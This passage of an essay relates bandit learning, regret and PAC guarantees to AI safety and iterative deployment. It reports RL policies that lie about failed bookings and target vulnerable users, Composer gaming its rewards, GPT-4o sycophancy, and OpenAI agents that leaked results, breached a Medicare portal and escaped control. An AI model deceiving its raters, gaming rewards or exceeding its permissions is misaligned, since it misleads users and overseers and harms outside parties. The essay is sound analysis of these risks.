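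The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe, but it learned harmful behavior within a few iterations. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This exploits a gap in the rater's knowledge, much as other policies exploited faulty verifiers.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience at first, which could raise their later ratings in the same conversation. The policy learned to leave out the negative consequences, which led many more users to go ahead and improved its ratings.

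The policy could also limit such behavior to the users it worked on. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users gave positive ratings for harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference from the original model, so a developer who looked only at averages could easily have missed the problem.

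Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as much as 75% of the training data, had little effect on the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it classified as harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead.

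The experiments included no real users, and Williams and colleagues call the setting with undecided users unrealistic. The experiments show that training can find and reinforce this kind of influence when ratings reward it, but they don't measure how often real ratings do. Paid raters may be harder to target because a policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its response.

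Over a longer period, a model's outputs may also change what users like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions. In the paper's mathematical model, users pick their favorites from a model's outputs, the developer trains the next model on those picks, and the users' preferences drift toward whatever the new model produces.

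For example, suppose a model writes 55% of its responses in one style and 45% in another, and users at first like both equally. Assume also that users choose from many candidates and that their preferences move halfway toward the model's current mixture in each round. Their choices depend strongly on their preferences (a sharpness of 5 in the paper's formula). The first style's share over the next five rounds is 55%, 61%, 76%, 94% and 99.7%. The average rating rises from 0.5 to about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match with users' preferences. The second style would have taken over with the same rise in ratings if it had started at 55%.

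Wei and colleagues prove that adding enough data from a fixed reference collection in every round prevents this. The model and the users then approach the same equilibrium wherever they start. Because of the constants in its sensitivity bound, the proof works only if reference data make up more than five sixths of the training data, even when users barely distinguish between outputs. A real system may need far less. The equilibrium depends on the reference collection, so the developer still has to decide what belongs in it.

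## What regret and PAC guarantees say about single harmful actions

In 10,000 rounds of the three-option example, UCB1's guarantee keeps the average total loss below about 616 units. It limits only the total, so the learner could lose a little in thousands of rounds or a lot in a few hundred. The learner can lose at most one unit in any round, but only because of the assumption that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

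Suppose the learner also had an option D that loses 1,000 units every time. UCB1 would have to be set for a range of about 1,000 units, which would make its intervals a thousand times as wide. It starts by trying every option, so it would choose D at least once, and even one trial is unacceptable if D is a drug that kills the patient. Its guarantee would still hold if it chose D 78 times on average.

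### What each guarantee counts

Simple regret is the gap between the best option and the one the learner settles on at the end. Bad choices before the last step don't count, as *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) points out, so researchers call minimizing it a pure exploration problem. It suits an engineer who tests designs in a simulator and builds only the winner, but in a drug trial it doesn't measure what happens to the participants.

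Low simple regret and low cumulative regret conflict. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved in *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) that the lower the limit on a learner's cumulative regret, the higher its smallest achievable simple regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi write the relation after $n$ rounds as

$$r_n \ge e^{-C R_n},$$

where $r_n$ is the simple regret, $R_n$ is the cumulative regret and $C$ is a positive constant. If $R_n$ grows like $\ln n$, the right-hand side shrinks only as a power of $n$. A learner that tests all options equally often can make its simple regret shrink exponentially, but its cumulative regret then grows in proportion to $n$. In the three-option example, 10,000 equally divided tests would lose about 1,667 units. Afterwards, the chance of settling on the wrong option would be less than one in $10^{57}$.

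*Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) describes the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework as another approach to pure exploration. The learner's final choice must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a simple way to achieve this in the example is to try each option 958 times, because all three averages are then within 0.05 of the true rates with a probability of at least 95%. This learner deliberately tries B 958 times, and in the remaining cases (at most 5%) its final choice can be as bad as B.

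In reinforcement learning, a PAC bound usually limits the number of rounds or episodes in which the learner loses more than $\varepsilon$. Smaller losses don't count toward that limit, so with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ a learner could choose A forever and lose 200,000 units in a million rounds without violating the bound.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill's *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) proposed a stricter standard, Uniform-PAC, which limits the number of such mistakes for every $\varepsilon$ at once. Suppose that, with high probability, the learner loses more than $\varepsilon$ in at most $100/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, for every $\varepsilon$. It then loses at most $10/\sqrt{k}$ in its $k$-th worst round. Summing these limits over $T$ rounds gives a total loss of at most $20\sqrt{T}$. A Uniform-PAC guarantee therefore implies both an ordinary PAC bound and a regret bound. But $10/\sqrt{k}$ is above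 1 for the 99 worst rounds, so the learner could lose a full unit in each of them.

| Guarantee | What it limits | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative regret | The total loss | A few very bad rounds among many good ones |
| Simple regret | The loss from the final choice | Any number of bad rounds before it |
| PAC, final choice | The chance of a poor final choice | Any number of bad rounds before it |
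| PAC, number of mistakes | The number of rounds that lose more than $\varepsilon$ | The largest possible loss in each of those rounds |
| Uniform-PAC | The same number, for every $\varepsilon$ | The largest possible loss in a limited number of rounds |

### Why good learners have to try bad options

A better algorithm can reduce the number of bad trials only up to a point. Lai and Robbins's lower bound applies to every consistent learner, meaning one whose average number of trials of inferior options grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ in every problem of a given kind. This condition excludes a learner that always picks C, which would have no regret in the example but would do terribly wherever C was a bad option. The earlier rough figures of about 41 trials of B and 88 of A in 10,000 rounds come from this bound and amount to a total loss of about 30 units.

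To see why, imagine a second world in which B's true rate is slightly above 0.8 and the other rates are the same. B is the best option there, so a consistent learner has to choose it nearly always. The learner can tell the two worlds apart only by trying B. If half of $n$ trials of B return a yes, that record is about $e^{-0.223n}$ times as likely in the second world as in the real one. After 41 trials, that is about one in 10,000. A learner that gave up on B after 20 such trials would also give up on it in about 1% of runs in the second world, and would then choose the wrong option in nearly all the remaining rounds. Its average number of wrong choices would grow in proportion to $T$, so it wouldn't be consistent.

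Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, use this kind of argument to prove that the bound holds with high probability as well as on average. As $T$ grows, the chance that a consistent learner tries B at least about this often approaches 1.

If the learner already knew that no option could have a rate above 0.8, the second world would be impossible and the bound would no longer force it to try B. Someone who wants to avoid harmful trials therefore needs information about the options that doesn't come from trying them.

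### Rare runs with enormous losses

Fan and Glynn also calculate how likely the rare disastrous runs of UCB algorithms are. They study algorithms that attain the Lai-Robbins bound exactly, such as KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB1. For many kinds of continuous rewards, including normally distributed ones, they prove that

$$P(\text{Regret}(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for values of $x$ from a small power of $T$ up to a fixed share of $T$. The approximation is on a logarithmic scale, so it ignores constant factors. In 10,000 rounds, the chance of a loss in the thousands is on the order of one in several thousand. This is a heavy tail, since a normal distribution would make such losses almost impossible.

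These losses come from underrating the best option. About $\ln T$ unlucky rewards at the start are enough to make the learner rarely try it again, as happened to the greedy learner with C. An inferior option would need a number of lucky rewards proportional to $T$ to look best throughout a run, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows.

The tail is lighter for yes/no rewards. In the three-option example, about ten noes in a row from C would be enough to keep KL-UCB on A for most of the 10,000 rounds, and the chance of this is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. The probability of a loss above $x$ shrinks roughly as $x^{-1.76}$ in this example, because $\ln 0.2 / \ln 0.4$ is 1.76. The exponent gets closer to 1 as the best two options become more similar.

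In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) prove upper bounds on such tails for much broader classes of rewards. They also show that the class of all bounded rewards doesn't meet the condition from which Fan and Glynn derive the $1/x$ tail. For rewards with finitely many possible values, their upper bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound exactly.

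Wrong assumptions about the rewards make the tail of the regret distribution heavier. If rewards are normal and their variance is twice what KL-UCB assumes, the chance of regret above $x$ shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{x}$, and the average regret grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\ln T$. Fan and Glynn find a similar effect when each reward depends on the previous one.

More exploration makes the tail lighter. If an algorithm explores $1+b$ times as much, the chance of a loss above $x$ falls to about $x^{-(1+b)}$ or less. With normal rewards, exploring twice as much reduces the chance of a loss proportional to $T$ from about $1/T$ to about $1/T^2$. Over 10,000 rounds, that is a drop from about one in 10,000 to about one in 100 million. Fan and Glynn also prove that any learner with a tail this light in every problem of a given kind must try each inferior option at least $1+b$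 times as often as the Lai-Robbins bound requires. For $b = 1$, the minimum average loss in the three-option example would double from about 30 to about 60 units.

A website that runs thousands of separate tests may reasonably prefer the lower average, because its good and bad runs balance out. A hospital that runs one trial has no other trials to offset a bad result. The extra exploration protects the hospital against settling on an inferior drug for most of the trial, but it also requires more patients to take that drug.

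### The low-stakes condition

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that a guarantee about totals would be enough in low-stakes situations. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that the only thing that counts is average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

The formal version has two quantities. The first, $\rho$, is the most that one decision can cost, assuming that all later decisions are good. The second, $k$, is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train it on the results of an earlier one. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to lose no more than about

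$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

compared with an aligned system, meaning one that makes the decisions its designers would want. With $\rho = 1$ and $k = 1{,}000$, and leaving out constants, this gives the following limits.

| Decisions | Limit on the total loss | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | $10^6$ | 1 |
| $10^8$ | $10^7$ | 0.1 |
| $10^{12}$ | $10^9$ | 0.001 |

The limit rules out nothing for the first million decisions, since no system could lose more than one unit per decision. After a trillion decisions, the average loss is at most a thousandth of a unit, but the limit still allows a billion decisions that each lose the maximum. Such losses are acceptable only if $\rho$ is small. If one decision could lose a million units, the system would need $10^{18}$ decisions to bring the limit below one unit per decision. At a million decisions a second, that would take about 32,000 years.

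Christiano argues that under this condition the main remaining problem is finding a good training objective. For $k = 1$, his argument has four steps.

1. Suppose developers can calculate the value of each decision, assuming that aligned decisions follow it.
2. The cost of a decision is then the difference between its value and the value of the aligned decision at that point.
3. These costs add up to the total loss compared with a system that was aligned throughout. Each decision's value already assumes aligned decisions afterwards, so it equals the value of making the next decision well.
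4. An online learning algorithm can keep the sum of the costs to about $\rho\sqrt{T}$ by training on each decision as it arises. It doesn't have to predict unfamiliar situations in advance, because it trains on them when they occur.

The fourth step is a theorem for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, but only if the loss is convex, so that small steps downhill lead to the lowest point. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so for them Christiano relies on an informal argument. He argues that if gradient descent can't find the best network, this hurts both aligned and unaligned systems, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training could find. He also argues that any satisfactory alignment method has to explain why an aligned system isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one.

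One commenter objected that people, or some other system, might do better than the best network training can find. In that case, the network would need to be compared with whatever would otherwise make the decisions. Christiano's argument explains why a similar bound is plausible for neural networks, but doesn't prove one. He said he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise.

The first step is a stronger assumption, since the value of a decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. Christiano accepts that developers can't calculate these values and would have to settle for a weaker goal. He also warns that low-stakes situations can be dangerous. Even if strong safeguards slow down every big change, an AI system could still make things worse in thousands of small steps that nobody understands. Retraining corrects small mistakes only if the feedback shows that they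 are mistakes.

### Does low regret in training protect later decisions?

In an online exchange with Christiano, a critic asked whether a regret bound could also protect a system after deployment. Some bounds hold for any sequence of inputs, so they still hold when the inputs change. If total regret can't exceed about $\sqrt{T}$ and the learner has already accumulated that much in training, it can add almost no more after deployment.

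Christiano replied that using up the regret in training is infeasible because developers don't know the exact bound and would have to find every mistake the system could make. The critic pointed out that a system whose losses are 1,000 units below the bound could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating it. Christiano agreed. The bound guarantees good average performance over a long enough sequence, and ruling out 1,000 bad answers in a row takes 1,001 questions. A system that developers train and then deploy could perform arbitrarily badly until they collect corrective data, which is usually too late if the failure is catastrophic.

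The critic also worried that human feedback might be very slow compared with how fast AI systems act, which means a large $k$ in the low-stakes formula. Christiano accepted that the unused regret could appear after deployment and would then take more feedback to correct, but he was fairly optimistic that people could teach a system enough in training to prepare it for unfamiliar inputs. He thought that if his method worked at all, it could more likely than not reduce the human's role to answering small questions or remove it entirely.

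He proposed applying an average guarantee to testing. Suppose one system repeatedly checks whether another is safe, and 10% of its checks fail. The second system can still fail on fewer than 10% of inputs, because the first can repeat its checks before anyone deploys the second. Mistakes in testing do little harm, so good average performance is enough. But the checks still have to include the kinds of input on which the second system would fail.

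### Limiting what a test can cost

Conservative bandit algorithms limit how much reward a learner can risk on tests. The learner has a default option, and after every round, the learner's total reward must, with high probability, be at least a set share of what the default would have earned. Suppose A is the default, its rate of 0.6 is known, and the share is 90%. If a test might return 0, the learner has to choose A nine times before each test. As it learns more about C, it can count on some reward from C and test it more often.

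This keeps the learner from falling far behind the default early on, but it still limits only a total. If a test could lose 1,000 units, the learner could try it after choosing A about 16,700 times. The rule delays a test with a large possible loss until earlier results can offset that loss, but a patient's death doesn't become acceptable because earlier patients did well.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

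A learner that never tries dangerous options needs another source of information about them. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) use a mentor, who could be a person or a policy known to be safe. Their agent ranks possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across these models. If the mentor's policy might do much better than this worst case, the agent sometimes lets the mentor choose the action.

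Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero. With enough pessimism, it will also probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even one its designers haven't thought of. The guarantee covers any class of events up to a chosen level of complexity. But the method requires the true world to be among the models the agent considers, and the calculations are impractical in general.

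In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) look for a guarantee without Bayesian beliefs. In their problem, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The learner tries to maximize the product of these chances, so small risks add up. With a risk of one in 10,000 per round, the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is about 37%. An average risk that approaches zero is therefore not enough, and the goal is for the total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero.

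The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor what to do, and the share of rounds in which it asks must also approach zero. It can apply the mentor's advice to similar situations under an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

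Here $\mu(x,y)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action $y$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. If the mentor's action in situation $x'$ was safe, then taking that action in a similar situation $x$ is nearly as safe as taking the action the mentor would choose in $x$.

Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. If a learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below the mentor's by an amount that approaches 1. This means the learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

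The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help the learner in another. Suppose there are 100 million rounds, a million equally likely sections and two possible actions. The learner asks for help 100,000 times, so it has no advice about at least 90% of the sections. It guesses there and is wrong half the time, or in about 45 million rounds. With $L = 1$, local generalization keeps the average risk of catastrophe from a wrong guess to one in four million. Over 45 million wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

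The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The learner proposes each action using Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives more weight to candidate policies that have agreed with the mentor. It takes the proposed action only if the current situation is close to an earlier one in which it asked for help and the mentor took the same action. Otherwise it asks for help. It also asks at random in some rounds so that Hedge can keep learning. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each one.

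If $n$ numbers describe each situation, then over $T$ rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and some properties of the problem, the learner's extra risk and the number of times it asks for help are at most about

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}.$$

With one number and a million rounds, the extra risk is about 1% and the learner asks for help in about 10% of rounds. With ten numbers, reducing the extra risk to 10% takes $10^{21}$ rounds, and the learner asks for help in about a third of them. The result shows that the goal is achievable in principle, but the guarantee is weak for systems that face complicated situations. A given learner also doesn't necessarily become safer the longer it runs, because it chooses its settings for a planned number of rounds. Planning for more rounds makes it more cautious about what counts as familiar.

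A learner can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds the goal of earning a high reward. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem resembles Ortner's example of a permanent first choice, with one action leading to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. Many regret guarantees avoid this problem by resetting the learner, by assuming that it can always recover, or by comparing it with the best policy from its current state onwards. The last standard, like ordinary regret, ignores the damage the learner has already done.

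The paper compares the learner with a mentor who started from the same state. It proves that, under similar assumptions, the average loss per round and the share of rounds in which the learner asks questions both approach zero, even if the learner never returns to an earlier state. The learner only has to do as well as the mentor, who may not be the best possible.

Both guarantees rely on the learner recognizing unfamiliar situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of two X-rays, one showing a spot 3 mm wide and the other a spot 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer rises sharply above 3 mm, the learner has to treat the two nearly identical X-rays as different. If it treats them as similar, it will apply the mentor's advice about the smaller spot to the larger one without asking.

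## Deployment followed by correction as a bandit process

A company that releases a model, watches how people use it and then revises it follows a loop much like a bandit learner's. The loop runs at two levels, because the model chooses each response and the company chooses which version to run.

| Part of the loop | For a single response | For a version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Option | A reply or an edit | The version the company releases |
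| Reward | A thumbs up, or an edit that the user keeps | Average ratings, incident reports, staff judgements |
| Delay | Seconds to hours | Days to months |
| Update | A training step | Keep, retrain, restrict or withdraw the version |

At both levels, the feedback is new and concerns the current policy, so it can reveal errors that a frozen reward model would repeat. But a bandit learner receives a reward after every choice, and that reward is right on average, whereas a company receives only what users and monitoring tools report. The company's model can also harm people who never use it.

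As with any other option, use can reveal that the tests overrated a version, but a version that they underrated never reaches users.

### The case for learning from releases

OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment and has defended it for years. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. So it releases new systems to a gradually growing group of people and improves the safeguards as it learns. It also argued that society needs time to adjust.

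In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden jump. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, in which experience with each one helps to make the next one safe. If that is right, OpenAI argues, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

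In bandit terms, every new model is an untried option, and results from its predecessor are informative only if similar models behave similarly. Suppose each small step in capability can change the average harm per use by at most 0.01. If a company releases and corrects a model after every step, each release can add at most 0.01. If it takes twelve steps in private first, the release could add 0.12. But if one step can give a model a new way to cause harm, no such limit applies, and the last model's good record is weak evidence about the next.

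OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says it may have to test some future systems in secure settings or limit them to trusted users. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized the statement for still favoring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

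In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects more fundamentally, arguing that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. No later update could make up for a deployment that killed everyone, so deploying under that risk fails the low-stakes condition however quickly the company retrains its models.

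### Where the loop can break

The best-known case against relying on iteration is *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He agrees that trying designs and fixing what goes wrong works well in most technical fields. He argues that if it also works for AI alignment, humanity will probably survive, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't work.

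The essay mentions two familiar cases: a sudden jump in capabilities that leaves no time for a second attempt, and a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Most of it is about more ordinary failures, which correspond to problems with a bandit learner's feedback.

| Failure | Wentworth's example | Problem for a bandit learner |
|---|---|---|
| Problems become hidden | A manager pays programmers to reduce error messages, so they write software that fails silently | The reward rises because the measurement gets worse |
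| Nobody knows what to look for | A cheap fusion generator works as promised, but anyone could turn it into a bomb | The reward doesn't reflect the danger |
| Harm takes years to appear | Tests of leaded gasoline would have needed decades to show the damage | The learner makes too many choices before it can update |
| The goal is hard to measure | Trial and error can find what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether he should | The reward is only a proxy |

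The voting example comes from Paul Christiano, who proposed the low-stakes condition. Wentworth considers RLHF especially bad because human judges systematically overlook some problems. Training on their judgements removes the problems they notice and favors those they miss, so developers see fewer warning signs even if the system is no safer.

One commenter objected that iteration can partly work, since RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and that RLHF might be enough if alignment turns out to be moderately difficult. Wentworth replied that such middle cases are rare. He argued that companies will fix the problems customers notice anyway, so extra research on RLHF would matter only if alignment were slightly too hard for ordinary product development. He put the probability that relying on iteration fails for artificial general intelligence close to 1. His examples make the failures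 plausible but don't establish a probability that high. The commenter also pointed out that Christiano considers the measurement problem far less serious than Wentworth does.

Another commenter thought the real danger was irreversible catastrophe rather than a sudden jump. Iteration may eventually find a solution, but it isn't guaranteed to find one before a deadline. Batched bandit learners need surprisingly few updates, but only when each batch tests every promising option and returns accurate rewards.

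Reasoning alone, the practical alternative to iteration, isn't obviously better. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) argues that people have a poor record of solving problems this way, because errors build up in long, untested arguments. It recommends making more of the alignment problem testable. Wentworth and his critics agree on this point, since he supports research that makes hidden problems visible enough to iterate on.

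### A new version every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the closest match to a bandit loop in a commercial language model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use.

1. Users work with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
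2. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behavior more likely.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results are good.

The cycle takes about five hours, and users usually react within an hour of an edit. Most coding models train mainly in simulated environments. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor tries to make its own simulations as realistic as possible, but Jackson and colleagues say the user is the hardest part to simulate. Live training avoids this problem because the users are real.

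At full speed, Cursor could release about 1,750 checkpoints a year. Frequent releases keep the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make overoptimization more likely.

Cursor compared the model with an earlier version in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. The number of agent edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures without sample sizes or margins of error. Chance may be a smaller concern than the choice of measures, which resemble the rewards used in training, so the model could score better on them without becoming more useful. If 80% of edits had lasted before, about 15,000 independent edits in each group would make a relative rise of 2.28% four times its standard error.

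Jackson and colleagues report two ways Composer did learn to exploit its rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures did not count against it.

Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a success rate of 30%. A model that attempts everything succeeds on 60% of tasks. If it breaks its tool calls on all the hard tasks, only the easy ones remain in the data. The recorded success rate rises to 90%, while the true rate falls to 45%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

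In the other exploit, Composer asked users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, to avoid penalties in the part of the reward that depended on its edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never penalized asking too many. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the change through monitoring and revised the reward.

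This behavior could also have improved one of the measures in the A/B test. Suppose Composer makes 100 edits and users keep 80. If it replaces the 20 riskiest edits with questions, and users would have kept 8 of those, they now keep 72 out of 80. The share of edits kept rises from 80% to 90%, although users get fewer useful edits. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that its 2.28% gain came from this, but it can't be ruled out from this measure alone.

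Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in live training because real users want their work done, and that each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. That was true here only because people examined Composer's behavior and changed how Cursor calculated the reward. The training loop could not have corrected either exploit by itself, since both raised the score it was optimizing. More users and faster updates would have reinforced the exploits sooner. Training against a fixed verifier has the same limitation, but Cursor's staff could compare the reward with what users were experiencing.

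Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks, so users might respond only every few hours. Feedback would then arrive later and less often, but it could give a more accurate reward because each reaction would concern a finished piece of work instead of one edit.

### A release that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users too much, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

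OpenAI had tested the changes separately and found each one beneficial. An invented example shows how they could still cause trouble together. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings make up a share $u$ of the total reward, the frank answer gets $0.8 - 0.2u$ and the flattering one gets $0.5 + 0.3u$, so the flattering answer earns more once $u$ exceeds 0.6. If $u$ starts at zero, three changes that each raise it by 0.25 would be harmless alone, but together they would make the flattering answer earn more reward.

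OpenAI's tests before the release also missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

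OpenAI's A/B test collected new feedback from users on the model it planned to release. The test measured users' immediate approval, which wasn't what OpenAI wanted to maximize, and a larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A policy that influences its raters can make this problem worse.

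OpenAI corrected the update quickly once it was public. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Staff monitored early use, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

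That is a short delay, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI, which means at least 71 million on an average day. If most of them received the update, a huge number of conversations took place before the first correction. OpenAI also had an earlier version to restore. In the three-option example, restoring it is like going back from B to A. The learner loses less but doesn't discover C.

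OpenAI afterwards decided that problems such as deception and sycophancy could block a release even when users like the model. It also planned specific tests for sycophancy. These changes add a check that good user ratings can't override, which collecting more ratings would not do.

### A pause that worked, and what it couldn't undo

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI described a smaller deployment as evidence for its approach. During limited use within the company, an internal model that can work on its own for long periods did things that the existing tests hadn't predicted. For example, it published results on a public website although its instructions allowed it to share them only in an internal chat. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

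OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. OpenAI then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

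This is a good example of learning from the current policy's behavior, and restricting access first kept the trial small. But the replay tested situations that OpenAI already knew about. Because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, the model may not have repeated the same actions, so some of the improvement may not have come from the safeguards.

A pause also can't reverse everything that happened before it. The model published results that improved a method for training a small language model quickly, the goal of a public contest. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This leak did little harm, but withdrawing a model wouldn't undo a leak of confidential information either.

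### Months before anyone noticed

On July 20, OpenAI reported that it had observed no serious evasion. It didn't yet know that another of its agents had already gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website. The agent had been researching medical spending when it entered a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the date of the access as June 18, or June 19 in Australia.

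Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the later events from government documents that a minister released on November 23. The dates in this table are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
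| September 11 | Staff at the agency see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

Up to 54 of the 88 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 before it told the agency. Once the email arrived, confirming the problem and closing the portal took about five and a half days, so a faster repair would have shortened the process very little. Australia's own monitoring hadn't detected the breach either. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why.

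OpenAI discovered the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Detecting that attack led OpenAI to the earlier breach, which nothing in the original loop had flagged. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation before briefing agencies in detail. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

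The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so delaying a public release wouldn't have prevented the breach. Once a test can reach outside systems, it is already a deployment for the people who depend on those systems. These people don't rate the agent's work, and their losses aren't counted in its reward unless somebody finds out about them and adds them.

Other cases suggest that the delay wasn't unusual. In September OpenAI published six incident reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026), and in October it published four more. Forlini reported that OpenAI classified two of the October incidents as critical but hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Disclosure deadlines can shorten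 the time between discovering an incident and disclosing it, but they don't help a company discover it.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that the company lost control of agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had disclosed only 27 of these cases. If those figures are right, a count of only the public cases would have been too low by a factor of about three.

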